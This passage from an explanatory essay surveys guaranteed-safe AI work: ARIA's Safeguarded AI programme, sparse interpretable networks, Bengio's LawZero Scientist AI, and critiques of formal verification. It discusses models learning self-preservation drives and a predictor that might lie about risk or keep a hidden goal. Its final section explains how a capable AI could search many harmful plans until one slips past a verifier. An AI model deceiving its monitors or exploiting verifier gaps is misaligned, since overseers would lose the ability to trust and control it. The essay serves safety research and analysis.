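Dalrymple had a chance to build guaranteed safe AI at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. ARIA's programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million. Its original thesis, from early 2024, was that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and that demonstrating this would help build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". The plan had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, AI trained to use the tools, and applications such as balancing an energy grid. ARIA (2024) announced the first funding call that November, offering £3.5 million for one of these areas.

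A year later, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected, and that AI companies would soon build models with the necessary skills anyway. ARIA therefore moved the £18 million set aside for that training to the tools.

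ARIA then dropped the second round of applications that control physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the aim had been to demonstrate a way to deploy AI with much less risk than a general-purpose chat service. Rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

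In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and will end in late 2027. One candidate for a demonstration is a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, whose parts now communicate over the internet instead of dedicated wires. An American military research programme provides a good precedent, since verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by its testers, even aboard a manned helicopter.

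The programme's purpose has changed as well as its method. The first plan was to put a checker around powerful AI, while the new one is to use AI to strengthen things that other AI might attack. Ammann still lists a controller with a monitor and a verified backup among the later possibilities, but the programme will probably end without testing whether a gatekeeper can make a leading general-purpose model safe.

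Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will have to trust the specifications and assumptions behind them, and so must learn to audit these. Part of the programme therefore develops ways for AI to help people write specifications and find gaps in them. While a checker catches an AI's false proof, no program can catch a specification that differs subtly from what people wanted. Ammann considers it an open question how far AI will remain reliable enough to help.

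### Networks trained to be readable

Another way to meet Soares's requirement is to make the trained part itself more transparent. Researchers usually train a network first and try to explain it afterwards, but some now train networks in ways meant to make them easier to understand.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes an attempt at OpenAI in which the team forced most of a language model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything that the model did not need for one simple task, such as completing a piece of Python code. They report that what remained often contained neurons for natural concepts, with a few connections that people could easily understand. Some of these circuits were simple enough to draw on a whiteboard.

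OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* explains that setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size leaves smaller circuits to understand but makes the model worse at predicting text. Larger models reduce this trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion parameters, more than 10,000 times as many. In the post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, one of the researchers says that sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, and that developers will probably never train a leading model this way.

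Most of what these models do is also still unexplained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether a short description of when a single weight matters still held on new text. The descriptions held for about 10% and 15% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with about 1% in an ordinary model of similar size.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report the opposite trend, with models becoming easier to interpret as the computing used to train them grew a thousandfold. At the company Guide Labs, they trained the models to predict text while organising what they learned around concepts that people understand. The largest, Steerling-8B, links each passage it writes to the relevant words of the prompt, human concepts and training data. It performs about as well as open models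 trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing.

The two results can both be right, because they concern different kinds of readability. It helps an auditor to know that a concept such as "medical advice" contributed to an answer, but a circuit that shows each step is far more informative. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey from April 2026, describes a similar range of readability. Simple additive models show exactly how each input affects the result, but perform only moderately. Some methods that send each language to its own part of the network improve performance, but according to the survey they show only which part handles which language.

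People may also be able to extract an algorithm from a trained network and discard the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned it into a Python program, and the researchers then proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including ones that were not in the network's training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The program would satisfy even a strict reading of Soares's requirement, but nobody knows how much of what a large language model does could be reproduced by a short program.

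### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

For open-ended tasks, nobody can write a world model by hand as the doctors did for the pump. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wants to train one. In June 2025 he founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build a system called Scientist AI. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

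Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that dangerous behaviour in today's models comes from how developers train them. Imitating human writing can teach a model human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers for their effect on the people or programs that score them. Scientist AI would change both stages.

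Software would relabel the data before training. If a website claims that a herb cures cancer, the data would record that this website made this claim on this date. The system would treat whether the herb works as a separate unknown and assign it a probability. A story in which a robot begs not to be switched off would then be evidence about what people write, and the system would have no reason to imitate it.

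Bengio and colleagues forbid any part of training from depending on the consequences of the system's own answers. If the system forecasts a bank run, for example, publishing the forecast might frighten customers into withdrawing their money, which would make it come true. If developers kept whichever version had the best record after release, they would favour versions that brought about what they predicted. Events like this bank run may enter the data for a later system, but only as ordinary records.

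The predictor would also act as a guardrail by estimating how much an answer or action raises the risk of harm. The measure is the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If staying silent carries a 0.1% risk and answering carries 0.5%, the change is

$$\ln\frac{0.005}{0.995} - \ln\frac{0.001}{0.999} \approx 1.6$$

With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold the answer.

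The obvious worry is that training might still produce a predictor that lies about risk. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most

$$C \times R$$

Suppose the possible predictors are grouped by how well they do in training. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that $R$ is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which hardly ever happens by chance, and that $C$ is modest because nothing in the training rewards such coordination. With made-up values of one in a trillion for $R$ and a million for $C$, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

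The multiplication is valid, so the result depends on $R$ and $C$, whose values come from arguments rather than measurements. Training can produce behaviour that almost no random network would show, such as speaking French, so a tiny $R$ is not very reassuring without a good reason to believe that $C$ is modest. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues have not yet written the full algorithm for relabelling the data. They concede that a hidden goal could in principle survive in parts of the network whose activity is never put into words, though they think it would have to show up in the system's explanations or in a pattern of errors that training penalises.

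LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. The first product would monitor other companies' models and block actions it rated too risky. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from Nvidia to train and test its components at a larger scale.

### A proof about a model of the world

The main objection to all this work is that a proof about a model of the world applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are out of reach in the near term. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the guarantee covered only bugs in the program and not the landing itself. By the figures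 Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

Dickson's hardest case comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which gives the example of an AI that screens DNA orders for anything that could harm people. To predict what a new virus would do, Dickson argues, someone would have to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Nobody could collect the data needed to start the simulation either, since Google's researchers took years to map a millionth of one brain.

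A reader replied under the essay that this argument is aimed at a stronger proposal than the one being made. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest machines that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, and proving that requires comparing sequences, not simulating bodies. The reader is right about the listed pathogens, but the objection to the broader example still stands, because a new virus would not be on the list.

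Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection and gave three answers. First, the world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee rather than a false one. That is honest, but if the model is poor enough, the verifier could approve almost nothing. Second, they argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated plans would prove that accurate world models are possible. It would, but the model might exist only in the AI's weights, where no verifier could use it. Third, they say that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down for others to dispute. This is the most convincing answer, though it supports calling such systems auditable more than calling them guaranteed. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, favors formal verification as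 one method among several but thinks many papers overstate what it can do.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. A chatbot's user, for example, cannot see what is running on the server. Ammann accepts the point and lists it among the programme's open problems, with cryptographic proofs and secure supply chains as possible remedies.

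AI progress since 2024 has supported part of Dickson's argument. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but saw little evidence that it would help with models of physics or biology. The great successes of 2026 are in mathematics, where there is no physical world to model. *AI and World Models* (2026) makes a related point: if Scientist AI works, people could build an "Engineer AI" whose designs come with proofs that ordinary software checks, but both systems would need the same world model and face the same difficulties with it. ARIA's move to cybersecurity, whatever the reasons for it, also fits Dickson's objection, because a program's environment consists mostly of other programs.

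The objection becomes stronger as the AI becomes more capable. The formula $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ assumes a limit on how often the world model is wrong, whatever the AI proposes. Suppose that the verifier wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If the AI searches a million harmful plans, about 100 will pass, and it will choose the one that best serves its goal. This can happen without any intent to deceive, just as Layzell's search turned a circuit board into a radio without any such intent.
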